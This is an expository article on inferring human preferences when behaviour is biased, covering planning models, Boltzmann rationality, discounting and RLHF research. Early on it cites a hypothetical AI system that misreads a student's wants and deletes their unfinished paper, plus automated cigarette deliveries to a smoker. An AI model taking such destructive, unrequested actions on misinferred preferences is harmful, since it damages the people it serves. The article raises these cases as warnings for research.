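# Biases that preference inference should account for, and why the list cannot be assumed complete

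## Preferences, planning and bias: the basic notions

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do or say they would choose. Economists do it when they estimate how people weigh work against leisure, and social network engineers do it when they use past clicks to select the next story. Any method needs both a record of behaviour and an account of how wants lead to actions. People do not act on their wants perfectly, because they misjudge, put things off and give in to temptation. A method that ignores these failings will treat them as evidence of what people want. Researchers have built formal models of a handful of these failings, chiefly in machine learning, where they hope a machine could learn what to do for people by watching them.

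*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects the work to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Preference inference tries to work out what the student wanted, given this behavior.

An observer who assumes the student is rational has to treat everything that happened as chosen. This implies that the student likes losing sleep in pursuit of a deadline and then missing it, which is implausible. Allowing for random errors is of limited help, because they can go in either direction. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later, and random error gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other.

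Suppose instead that the observer believes people discount hyperbolically, which for now means that they give near rewards far more weight than distant ones. The finished paper is a distant reward, while the long nights of writing are near, so the observer may conclude that the student enjoys them. Shah and colleagues extend this example to an AI system that deletes the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

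They favour the planning fallacy as the explanation, which is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, found that people underestimate their own completion times but not other people's, and that when predicting their own they think about the plan and neglect how earlier projects went. If that happened here, the student wanted the paper in on time but underestimated how long it would take. The student's behaviour is the same in every version of the story, so what the observer infers the student wants depends on how the observer assumes the student gets from wants to actions.

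### World model, reward function, policy, planner

Researchers call the person whose behaviour they observe the demonstrator. A world model, *w*, consists of the states the demonstrator can be in, the actions they can take, and the transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), where T(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. It usually also includes a horizon, the number of steps the demonstrator acts for. For the student, a state might be the number of pages written and the days left, the actions might be writing and resting, and the transition probabilities would include the chance that a day of writing produces a finished page.

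A reward function, *r*, assigns a number r(s, a) to each state and action, representing how much the demonstrator values taking that action in that state. The scale is arbitrary because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the best behaviour (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*).

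A policy, π, gives the demonstrator's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. It therefore covers more than anyone is likely to observe, including what the student would do with three days left and no pages written, even if that never happens.

The planner, *D*, connects these parts:

π = D(w, r)

The planner takes the world model and the reward function and returns the policy, and it includes every way in which the demonstrator is rational or fails to be. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan (2020) about the 2019 paper, Rohin Shah called it the "planning module" and agreed that the phrase belonged in scare quotes. "Planner" means whatever turns the demonstrator's wants into actions, which need not be a separate part of the mind.

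By convention, the world model *w* holds the true transition probabilities, and any false beliefs belong to *D*. If a student thinks a page takes one hour when it takes three, *w* contains the true figure and *D* contains the mistake. Shah and colleagues build their overconfident simulated demonstrators this way, altering the probabilities with which the demonstrator plans and leaving the world unchanged.

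Reinforcement learning, the standard method for training a machine by reward, starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that earns high reward. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) had posed the problem for "observed, optimal behaviour", and most of the difficulty discussed here comes from no longer assuming that the behaviour is optimal.

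In practice an observer usually has a list of states and the actions that the demonstrator took in them. A Bayesian observer begins with a prior, which spreads belief over candidate reward functions. For each candidate the observer then computes how probable the recorded actions would be if the demonstrator had that reward function, and shifts belief towards the candidates that make the record probable:

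P(r | actions) ∝ P(r) × P(actions | r)

The last factor depends on the planner. A reward function by itself implies no actions, so computing P(actions | r) requires assuming something about *D*.

Armstrong and Mindermann list the usual reasons for inferring a person's reward function, even though copying their policy would be simpler. A reward function is generally much more compact than a policy, it carries over to new environments, and a machine that is supposed to outperform the person needs a measure of what counts as better.

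### The Bellman equation and the Boltzmann formula

Most work in IRL takes a perfect planner, or a nearly perfect one, as its starting point. The Bellman equation describes the perfect one:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states the action may lead to, assuming the demonstrator acts as well as possible from then on. A person can depart from this ideal in any part of the calculation.

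- **The reward**, r(s, a), is what the demonstrator gets at once.
- **The discount factor**, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks whatever comes later. At 0 only the immediate reward counts; close to 1 the distant future counts almost as much as the present.
- **The transition probabilities**, T(s′ | s, a), are the weights in the average over possible next states. The sign Σₛ′ belongs with them, since it does the averaging.
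- **The maximum**, maxₐ′, is the supposition that the demonstrator will pick the best action at the next step.
- **The sum** is the plus sign, which joins the present reward to the value of the future.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, generate a whole range of biased planners by changing these parts in turn. (They write the equation with the maximum on the outside, but the ingredients are the same.)

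Q appears on both sides of the equation, so we solve it by value iteration, which means starting from a rough guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. The rational demonstrator then takes the action with the highest Q in every state.

In a simplified version of the student's last evening, the effort of writing has a utility of −2, and writing gives an even chance of finishing the paper. A finished paper is worth 10 the next day, an unfinished one is worth 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Resting takes no effort and leaves the paper unfinished. No choices remain after the deadline, so the maximum over later actions drops out of the equation, and the value of writing is −2 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 10) = 2.5. The value of resting is 0, so a rational student writes.

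Suppose an observer sees the student rest but does not know what the paper is worth to the student. An observer who assumes the student plans perfectly will conclude that the paper is worth less than about 4.4, the value at which the expected benefit of writing equals the effort. An observer who thinks the student is a pessimist who believes the chance of finishing is one in ten cannot conclude this, because writing would have a value of −2 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = −1.1 to that student even if the paper were worth the full 10.

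People also rest on evenings when they ought to write for no particular reason. The usual way to allow for this is the Boltzmann formula, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The rationality parameter, β, sets how reliably the demonstrator takes the better action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the demonstrator comes closer to always choosing the best one. With the values just computed, 2.5 for writing and 0 for resting, a student with β = 1 writes on about 92 per cent of such evenings, and a student with β = 0.1 on about 56 per cent.

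Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes but assumes that better actions are more probable than worse ones. A demonstrator who makes the same mistake every evening does not fit this assumption. Shah told Filan that the person would have to flip a coin each time and get tails every time. An algorithm built on the formula is more likely to infer a reward function under which the mistake was a good idea.

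### What makes something a bias

A bias is a property of the planner and can be identified only relative to a reward function. Chan and colleagues call a demonstrator irrational if, for at least one reward function, the planner returns a policy with lower expected value than the best policy available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the shortfall as regret, the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the person follows, under the same reward function. A bias is systematic when departures from the best policy recur in the same direction and so do not average out over many choices.

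Neither definition works without *r*. If the paper is worth 10, the student who rests on the last evening has a regret of 2.5. If it is worth 4, writing has a value of −0.2, so resting is the right choice and the regret is zero. Whether the student was biased that evening therefore depends on how much the paper was worth to them, which nobody observed. Armstrong and Mindermann even construct a reward function under which everyone is always perfectly rational, by giving a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.

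Calling someone's behaviour biased requires at least a rough assumption about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone, and they call the missing premise a normative assumption. It may concern the reward function (students want their papers in on time) or the planner (people mostly come close to doing what is best by their own standards). People constantly make such assumptions about one another, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some of these assumptions and cannot have got them from observation alone.

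Asking the student surely helps, but the answer is also behaviour, subject to biases of its own. Armstrong and Mindermann point to evidence that people assess their own values differently when an interviewer merely changes the order of the questions. Chan and colleagues give a related reason for experimenting on simulated demonstrators. Researchers who were wrong about which biases affect their subjects' reports would stay wrong about the subjects' true preferences, but they know a simulated demonstrator's reward function because they chose it.

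*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes someone who smokes every day, regrets it and wishes to quit. Two accounts fit this behaviour. In one, the smoker values cigarettes above health and plans rationally. In the other, the smoker values health more but plans imperfectly, giving in whenever a cigarette is within reach. Both accounts predict the same daily smoking, so correct predictions can't show which is right. An algorithm selected for predictive accuracy could adopt the first account and predict the smoking perfectly, yet be wrong about what the smoker values. Acting on that error would do harm, for example if someone arranged regular deliveries of cigarettes.

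Even when two accounts make different predictions, the difference can be tiny. Steinhardt and Evans, in a 2017 essay on misspecified models, imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time, and may well score higher than one that includes the goal but makes small errors about how the task leads to it.

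A more detailed record of behaviour can help distinguish between some explanations. A smoker who throws away a full packet on Sunday night and buys another on Monday looks more like the second smoker than the first. Christiano, in a 2015 essay, considers the extreme case of having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He regards finding out what the person wants as an open problem even then. A perfectly accurate model of the person gives a perfect imitation, including the smoking. Going beyond imitation requires knowing which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and he calls the model of error "the main affair".

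Christiano also doubts that human behavior divides cleanly into aims and errors. He thinks people are not rational agents with some noise added, and that cognitive scientists might one day conclude that the question was badly posed. This is a real worry for the whole approach of modeling people as a planner and a reward function. He grants that a simple error model has been good enough so far in sufficiently narrow domains, and researchers have mostly worked in such domains. By 2019 they had IRL algorithms for demonstrators who are short-sighted, discount hyperbolically, occasionally act at random, are sensitive to risk, or have mistaken beliefs about the effects of actions.

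Shah and colleagues add examples of biases that a general algorithm should be able to capture: time inconsistency, wrong estimates of probability, and bounded computation, which they model as short-sighted planning. The point of their work, they write, is that people might have "systematic suboptimalities completely different from these examples". They concede that if researchers knew all the possible biases beforehand, it would certainly be better to use that knowledge.

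## Random error in choice

The minimal assumption about human error is that it is random. The Boltzmann formula builds in this assumption and has one number to set, the rationality parameter β. It does not explain why people make mistakes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that earlier work often fixes β at some convenient value or omits it, which amounts to setting it to 1.

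### What β does

For two actions whose values differ by *d*, the formula reduces to:

P(better action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

At β = 0, a person chooses at random, so an observer learns nothing from the choices. As β goes to infinity, a single choice of an option that a reward function ranks lower is enough to rule that function out, however small the difference in value. Between these extremes, the chance of a mistake depends on how much worse the chosen option is. With β = 1, a person choosing between two options takes the worse one about 38 per cent of the time if it is worse by 0.5, about 12 per cent if it is worse by 2, and less than 1 per cent if it is worse by 5.

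The formula depends only on the product of β and *d*. Someone with β = 1 who values A above B by 2 makes each choice with the same probability as someone with β = 2 who values A above B by 1. An observer who wants both numbers needs another source of information. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), for example, first fits the product, then estimates β separately and divides by it. The ambiguity hardly matters for one person making one kind of choice, since the scale of a reward function is arbitrary, but it does matter when the observer pools several people or several kinds of evidence, or has prior beliefs about how large the rewards are.

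### Occasional lapses

People sometimes make very bad mistakes, and the Boltzmann formula underestimates how likely they are. Suppose a taxi driver who nearly always finds a good route takes one that is worse by 10. With β = 1 and two routes to choose from, the formula gives this choice a probability of about 1 in 22,000. An observer who trusts the formula will sooner believe that the driver has some hidden reason to prefer the bad route than that this was a mistake.

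Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, address sparse noise, where most of the recorded behaviour is close to optimal but a small part may be badly wrong. Unlike Boltzmann noise, sparse noise does not make larger errors less likely.

Zheng and colleagues give every recorded action its own β, between 0 and 1, and infer it from the data. An action with β near 0 has almost no influence on the inferred rewards. The prior has to favour values very close to 1 while still giving meaningful probability to values near 0, and no standard distribution on that range has this shape. They therefore write β = exp(−g²) and put a Laplace distribution on *g*, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak keeps most actions fully reliable, and the tails let the algorithm disregard an action that makes no sense. The algorithm estimates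 each action's reliability given the current guess at the rewards, then re-estimates the rewards with each action weighted by its reliability, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

They tested this on simulated grid worlds in which 10 per cent of the paths were close to random. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than ordinary Bayesian IRL and a version with a normal distribution in place of the Laplace. They also tested it on over 3,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen, covering about 500 road segments. About 10 per cent of the training trips were detours or journeys without a passenger, when the driver is looking for a fare and has no destination. The method predicted held-out trips with passengers better than either alternative. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so the taxi data can test only the method's predictions.

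The lapses also have to be few. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models on people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns from the comparisons to score answers, and the language model is then trained to earn high scores. Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the underlying reward if the number of wrong labels grows more slowly than the number of comparisons. The guarantee doesn't cover a bias that corrupts a fixed share of all judgements, even a small one.

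### Eight evenings out of ten

Suppose a person values an early night (A) above another episode of a series (B), but something about the series pulls them in, and they take B on 8 evenings of 10. An observer assumes Boltzmann choice with β = 1. The best fit is the difference in value that makes the predicted frequency of A equal to the observed one:

value(A) − value(B) = ln(2/8) = −1.39

The estimate has the wrong sign. Its standard error depends on how much information each choice provides. For comparisons of this kind, the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives that information as p(1 − p) times the square of the contrast between the options. Here that is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 per evening, or 1.6 for ten evenings, so the standard error is 1/√1.6 = 0.79. A 95 per cent interval runs from about −2.9 to 0.2, so the observer can't yet rule out that the person prefers A.

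After a hundred evenings, with B chosen on 80 of them, the estimate is still −1.39, but the standard error has fallen to 0.25. The extra data have narrowed the interval to about −1.9 to −0.9, which excludes the true value, so the observer is now more certain of a wrong estimate.

Assuming a less reliable person, that is, a lower β, makes the observer less confident in the wrong answer but does not correct it. If the observer considers only two possibilities, that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1, each evening with B multiplies the odds in favour of B by exp(β), and each evening with A divides them by exp(β). Eight evenings with B and two with A therefore multiply the odds by exp(6β). At β = 1 the odds are about 400 to 1 for B, the wrong answer. At β = 0.1 they are 1.8 to 1, and at β = 0 they are even. No positive β brings them below even. With more evenings in the same proportion,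 the observer also becomes just as confident in the wrong answer at a low β, since a hundred evenings at β = 0.1 give the same 400 to 1 as ten at β = 1.

A negative β would reverse the sign, so that the person tends to pick the worse answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) allows for this by letting rationality vary with facts about the person giving the judgement, such as age or education, and take zero or negative values. But someone who prefers A and has a negative β behaves exactly like someone who prefers B and has a positive one. Liu and colleagues can separate rationality from reward only because their formula for rationality includes a fixed term, which their algorithm takes as given. This term is a normative assumption in the sense of the previous section, and it cannot be inferred from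 the ten evenings.

### How far a fitted β can stand in for a bias

The person in this example is a hard case because the pull reverses their choices. Many biases only make good choices less frequent, and a noise model may handle those well enough. Ghosal and colleagues argue that many systematic biases can be approximated this way, provided the observer estimates β from data.

They estimate β in a calibration phase by telling people (or simulated people) what to aim for, observing what those people do, and choosing the β that makes this behaviour most probable. Because the aim is known, they can estimate β without also having to infer the reward. The observer then uses that β to infer rewards it has not seen.

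The experiments use a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, and the reward function assigns a value to each colour. The observer gets only five pieces of evidence per inference, such as demonstrations of a route or comparisons of two routes. Ghosal and colleagues report a rescaled regret, which is 0 if the inferred reward leads to behaviour as good as the true reward would produce, and 1 if the behaviour is no better than random. They compare a default observer with β = 1, an observer with a fitted β, and one who knows exactly how the simulated person chooses.

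When the simulated people were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted observer did about as well as the one with full knowledge. The default observer did much worse on very noisy people, whose β it overestimated, but lost little when it underestimated β. Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with short proofs. If a person never errs, the true reward function is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the observer assumes, so a low guess does little harm. If the person does err, the probability of the mistaken choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−β × lost reward). For a mistake that loses 2 units of reward, this ceiling is 0.14 at an assumed β of 1 and 0.00005 at an assumed β of 5, so at the higher value a single mistake makes the observer nearly rule out the true reward function. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise guessing low when β is uncertain.

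They then gave the simulated people biases that the observer did not model. Fitting β helped with short-sighted people and with people who attend mainly to the most intense moment of an experience. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 when the observer modeled the biases fully. The standard errors are around 0.1, so the last two figures are not clearly different. With short-sighted people, a default β of 0.5 came closer to the fitted observer's performance and a default of 5 fell further behind, as the proofs suggest.

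Fitting β did not help with optimists, who overrate the chance of good outcomes. The best β for an optimist varied considerably between reward functions, so a value from calibration did not carry over to the next task. In some settings, the true reward also could not be identified. With a discount factor of 0.1 (extreme short-sightedness), a Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour closely and β hardly varied, but the fitted observer still did worse than the one who knew the bias, because nearly every candidate reward function fitted equally well. A good fit and a stable β are therefore not enough, and the true reward must also explain the behaviour better than the other candidates do.

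A pull can make a person choose the worse option more often than the better one. If the observer knows that A is better but sees the person choose B on 8 evenings of 10, calibration gives zero as the best non-negative β. The observer then ignores such evenings, which is better than learning the wrong preference from them but leaves the preference unknown.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study in which seven people each worked with five reward functions. They fitted β on four of the functions and tested on the fifth, for 35 trials in total. Fitting β improved inference from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made almost no mistakes. The gain was clearest when the algorithm could choose which kind of evidence to ask for (p = 0.0001). When β is known to be low, the algorithm can ask for comparisons, which have only two options,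 instead of demonstrations, in which a person can stray onto many uninformative routes.

The study is small, and its 35 trials came from seven people, so they are not 35 independent results. The demonstrations were also hard because the marker moved six steps a second and kept sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. This difficulty leads to slips of the fingers, the kind of error that a noise model suits best. Calibration also requires telling people what to want, which is easy with coloured tiles and much harder with health or work. Ghosal and colleagues caution against treating all human behaviour as Boltzmann-rational.

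### A separate β for each judgement

A single β per person is crude, since the same person may be reliable on one question but not on the next. Recent work lets β vary within a person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that uses a separate β for each feature of each question it asks, where zero means the person ignored that feature when answering. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, set β for each judgement according to how biased it looks.

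A language model acts as the judge. It reads the question, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability *b* that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The rationality parameter for that judgement is then:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − b)))

The threshold θ sets the value of *b* at which distrust begins, and *k* sets how abruptly it begins. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and *k* was 30, which makes β about 0.998 for a judgement with *b* = 0.2 and about 0.002 for one with *b* = 0.6. The formula therefore works almost like a switch, and a judgement with β near zero has almost no effect on the reward model.

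The judge assesses the choice as well as the question. In one puzzle, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and many rate "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller", which it cannot be. An answer that avoids this error is especially useful, and a method that discounted every answer to the puzzle would lose it. When Horter and colleagues based β on the question alone, the benefit disappeared.

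Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions. The smaller has 205 questions on eight biases, including anchoring, the gambler's fallacy, neglect of base rates and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger has about 29,000 test cases on 29 biases. For training, they used only simulated human judgements, labelling the biased answer as preferred three times as often as the sound one, which is close to the eight evenings out of ten. They also varied this ratio. The table gives the share of sound answers on the larger collection after training. Guessing between the two options would score about 50 per cent.

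| Biased to sound labels | β fixed at 1 | β set per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 to 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 to 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same language model scored 42.4 per cent before any of this training. At 3 to 1, fixed values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 also all ended up near 1.7 per cent, as expected from the arithmetic of the ten evenings. On the smaller collection, the adjusted β reached 49.2 per cent, against 9 to 10 per cent for the fixed values. That is a large gain over a model that has learned the biases, but it is no better than guessing, and the test had only 21 questions.

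The gains depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 types of bias where it was more than 85 per cent accurate, the share of sound answers was more than 80 percentage points higher than with the fixed β. For the four where it was less than 55 per cent accurate, the share rose by at most one point. The judge had the direction of some biases backwards, which Horter and colleagues corrected with 20 labelled examples per type. The method therefore relies on outside knowledge of which answers are mistakes, which comes from the judge's training and those examples. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but defend it because psychologists have documented these particular errors for decades.

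Since β stays between 0 and 1, the method can discount a biased judgement entirely but cannot reverse it, so the correct answer has to come from the remaining judgements. In the example of the ten evenings, a judge that recognised the pull of the series would discard the eight evenings with B and infer a preference for A from the other two. If the person had watched the series every evening, no evenings would be left from which to infer that preference.

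## Short-sightedness and inconsistent discounting

When someone often watches another episode instead of going to bed, a plausible explanation is that the episode is enjoyable at once, while the benefit of an early night arrives the next morning. A noise model can treat these choices as random errors, but it does not explain why they keep happening. People can neglect the future in several ways, and an observer who assumes the wrong one can be badly mistaken about what they want.

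### A cut-off, a steep discount and a hyperbola

A discount function d(t) is the weight that a planner gives to a reward *t* steps away, with d(0) = 1. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines three kinds that people often confuse. A planning horizon of *n* steps gives full weight to rewards up to step *n* and none to later ones. Exponential discounting gives a weight of γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor from the Bellman equation. Hyperbolic discounting gives a weight of 1/(1 + kt), and a larger *k* makes the discounting steeper. Myopia can mean either a short horizon or a low γ.

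| Weight on a reward that is | 1 step away | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon of 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.01 | almost 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Suppose a person must choose at the start between two directions, one leading to a reward of 1 after two steps and the other to a reward of 10 after five. A planner with a horizon of 3 takes the reward of 1, and would still take it if the far reward were a million. A planner with a discount factor of 0.4 also takes the reward of 1, because at the start it is worth 0.16 and the reward of 10 is worth only 0.10. But if the far reward were 100, it would be worth 1.02 at the start, and this planner would choose it.

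An observer who sees someone take the near reward of 1 and assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the far reward is worth less than 1.4 to that person. If the observer knows the factor is 0.4, this upper bound rises to about 15.6. If the observer knows the person looks only three steps ahead, they can't learn anything about the far reward's value from the choice. An observer who mistakes this cut-off for steep discounting will therefore infer an upper bound on the value of a reward the person never considered.

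### Preferences that reverse

An exponential discounter does not change plans merely because time passes. Each passing time step multiplies every remaining weight by the same factor, 1/γ, so the ranking of the options stays the same. Skalse and Abate cite a proof, going back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, that only exponential functions have this property.

Evans and colleagues illustrate hyperbolic discounting with a choice between 100 dollars and 110 dollars a day later. With *k* = 1 per day, 100 now is worth 100 and 110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the 100. But 100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and 110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the same person prefers to wait for the 110. The preference flips when the 100 is nine days away, because both options are then worth 10.

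A hyperbolic discounter switches to the smaller reward as it gets close, but a planner with a cut-off can switch the other way, to the larger reward. The planner with a horizon of 3 initially preferred the 1 to the 10. If the choice is still open two steps later, the 1 is available immediately and the 10 is three steps away, which is within the horizon, so the planner now prefers the 10. An observer who can watch a person's preference change over time may therefore be able to tell the two biases apart.

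People reverse their preferences, though not in every experiment. According to the psychiatrist George Ainslie, subjects did not reverse them when experimenters paid small sums over a single session. They regularly do when the reward is a comfort, such as relief from a loud noise, or when the money comes after weeks, months or years.

People also pay to take options away from themselves. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) gives the example of paying a personal trainer to force you out of bed for a workout at 6 a.m. Someone who could rely on themselves to follow their own plans would not need to be forced.

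A wish to commit oneself in advance helps identify inconsistent discounting, because preference reversals alone can have another cause. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) describes people who are perfectly patient but can only simulate future events imprecisely. They sensibly move each estimate towards what they expected beforehand, and move it further when the simulation is noisier. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay, they behave on average as if they discounted hyperbolically. Their preferences reverse, but they have no wish to bind themselves.

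### Naive and sophisticated planners

Even a known discount function does not settle what a person will do, because a plan also depends on what the person expects to do later. Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of planner. A naive planner assumes that their future self will weigh things as they do today. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts that the future self will have different priorities. For both, the value of an action *a* that lies *d* steps in the future is:

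EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

*U* is the undiscounted utility, and *a′* is the action the planner expects to take next. The naive planner works out *a′* with a delay of *d* + 1, as the choice looks from today, while the sophisticated planner uses a delay of 0, as the choice will look when the time comes. When either planner acts, *d* is 0.

Evans and colleagues use a small map with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a donut shop. The shortest route to the cafe passes the farther donut shop, and a detour avoids it. Suppose a donut is worth 6, the cafe is worth 13, and *k* is 1 per step. The nearer donut shop is 4 steps from the start and the farther one is 5. The cafe is 7 steps away by the short route and 9 by the detour.

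At the start, the cafe by the short route is worth 13/8 = 1.63, and the nearer donut shop is worth 6/5 = 1.2. Alice, who is naive, therefore sets off for the cafe by the short route. At the door of the second donut shop, a donut is worth 6 and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth 13/3 = 4.33, so she goes in. Beth has the same utilities but is sophisticated. She knows that the short route would end in a donut, which is worth 6/6 = 1 at the start. The detour to the cafe is worth 13/10 = 1.3, which also beats the nearer donut shop, so she takes it and eats at the cafe.

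Foresight does not always help Beth reach the cafe. If the cafe were worth 11, the detour would be worth only 1.1, and she would walk straight to the nearer donut shop. An observer who assumed that she plans consistently would see an efficient trip and conclude that she likes donuts best, although the cafe is worth almost twice as much to her. If the cafe were worth 20, she would know that she could resist the donuts at the door and would take the short route.

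Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute planner, who keeps their initial priorities. In their example, buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16 one step later, and the benefit of exercising gives 30 one step after that. With *k* = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, but at the gym the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. The resolute planner buys the membership and exercises, the naive planner buys it but doesn't exercise, and the sophisticated planner doesn't buy it. All three have the same reward and discount functions. Under exponential discounting, they would also all behave the same way, and optimally.

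### Is impatience a bias or a preference?

Someone with a discount factor of 0.4 consistently chooses a reward of 1 over a later reward of 10. Whether this is a mistake depends on how one measures the loss. By the person's own discount factor there is no loss, since the smaller reward is worth 0.16 and the larger one 0.10. Without discounting, the person has given up 9, though their behaviour is the same under either measure.

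Economists have a reason to call short-sightedness a preference. *Procrastination Talk* (2014), a lecture on behavioural economics, notes that present bias and time inconsistency are biases only relative to the standard model, in which people discount exponentially. That model requires consistency but allows any degree of patience. Someone who discounts steeply but exponentially carries out every plan, so they would not pay for a trainer to hold them to a 6 a.m. workout.

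Impatience looks more like a bias if it comes from something the person would want to correct. The patient people in Gabaix and Laibson's model underweight the future only because they foresee it poorly, so better forecasts would change their choices. Regret is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because once the 1 is spent, anyone would rather have the 10 still to come, even someone who would make the same choice again.

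The discount factor is therefore another normative assumption that an algorithm acting for people has to make. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests inferring rewards with the person's own discounting, then using the same discounting to choose actions for them. This counts impatience as part of what the person wants. The suggestion is presented as speculative, because nobody has treated discounting rigorously in learning rewards from people's stated preferences.

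Hyperbolic discounting is harder to accept as a preference because it makes people reverse their own plans, as when someone buys a gym membership and later chooses to go home instead. The reversal does not show which choice reflects what the person really wants. Evans and colleagues favor neither and treat the person's undiscounted utilities as their preferences. This is reasonable for lunch, since few people would defend caring much less about a meal because it is ten minutes away. It is much less obvious that a person's true preferences involve no discounting when the benefits of a decision take decades to arrive.

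### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans and colleagues use these planners to work backwards from a path to the person who walked it. Each candidate explanation has five parts:

- the utilities of the restaurants;
- the person's beliefs about which restaurants are open;
- the type of planner, which may be naive, sophisticated or free of discounting;
- the steepness of the discounting, *k*;
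- a noise parameter that does the work of β.

The algorithm starts with uniform priors over limited ranges and applies Bayes' rule to every combination of values on a grid. Each restaurant has an immediate utility and another one step later, so it can be tempting on arrival but disappointing afterwards.

A consistent planner would be unlikely to take Alice's path, because she would either go to the nearer donut shop or keep walking to the cafe. The algorithm therefore infers that Alice is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, the path also limits what her utilities can be. In the worked example above, if a donut is worth 6, the cafe has to be worth between 9.6 and 18. Below that range she would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and above it she would have resisted the donut. Evans and colleagues likewise find that the cafe is worth more to her than the donut shop, but not too much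 more.

Beth's detour has more possible explanations. She may be avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. The algorithm keeps both explanations, along with the possibility that her choices are very noisy. It infers that she likes noodles only to the extent that it assigns probability to her having believed the shop was open.

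In one case, the algorithm is given three trips by one person, who eats at a donut shop twice and at the cafe once. On the cafe trip, the person takes the same detour as Beth. The algorithm assigns a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) to the person preferring the cafe. A version that doesn't model time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise, which also makes its predictions of later choices vague.

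The 0.59 is modest and depends on the priors. It rises as the prior probability of very noisy behaviour falls, so an observer who initially thought people were erratic would learn less from the detour. Still, including an explicit bias in the model can lead an observer to infer that the person prefers the option they choose less often, which a positive β cannot do. This inference is possible because the detour is hard to explain if the person simply wanted a donut. The previous section's record of eight evenings in ten contained no such clue.

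### Comparing the algorithm with human judges

Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same behaviour. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations chosen from the most common answers in a pilot study. The highest-rated explanation for Alice's path was that she gave in to temptation, and for Beth's path it was that she avoided temptation.

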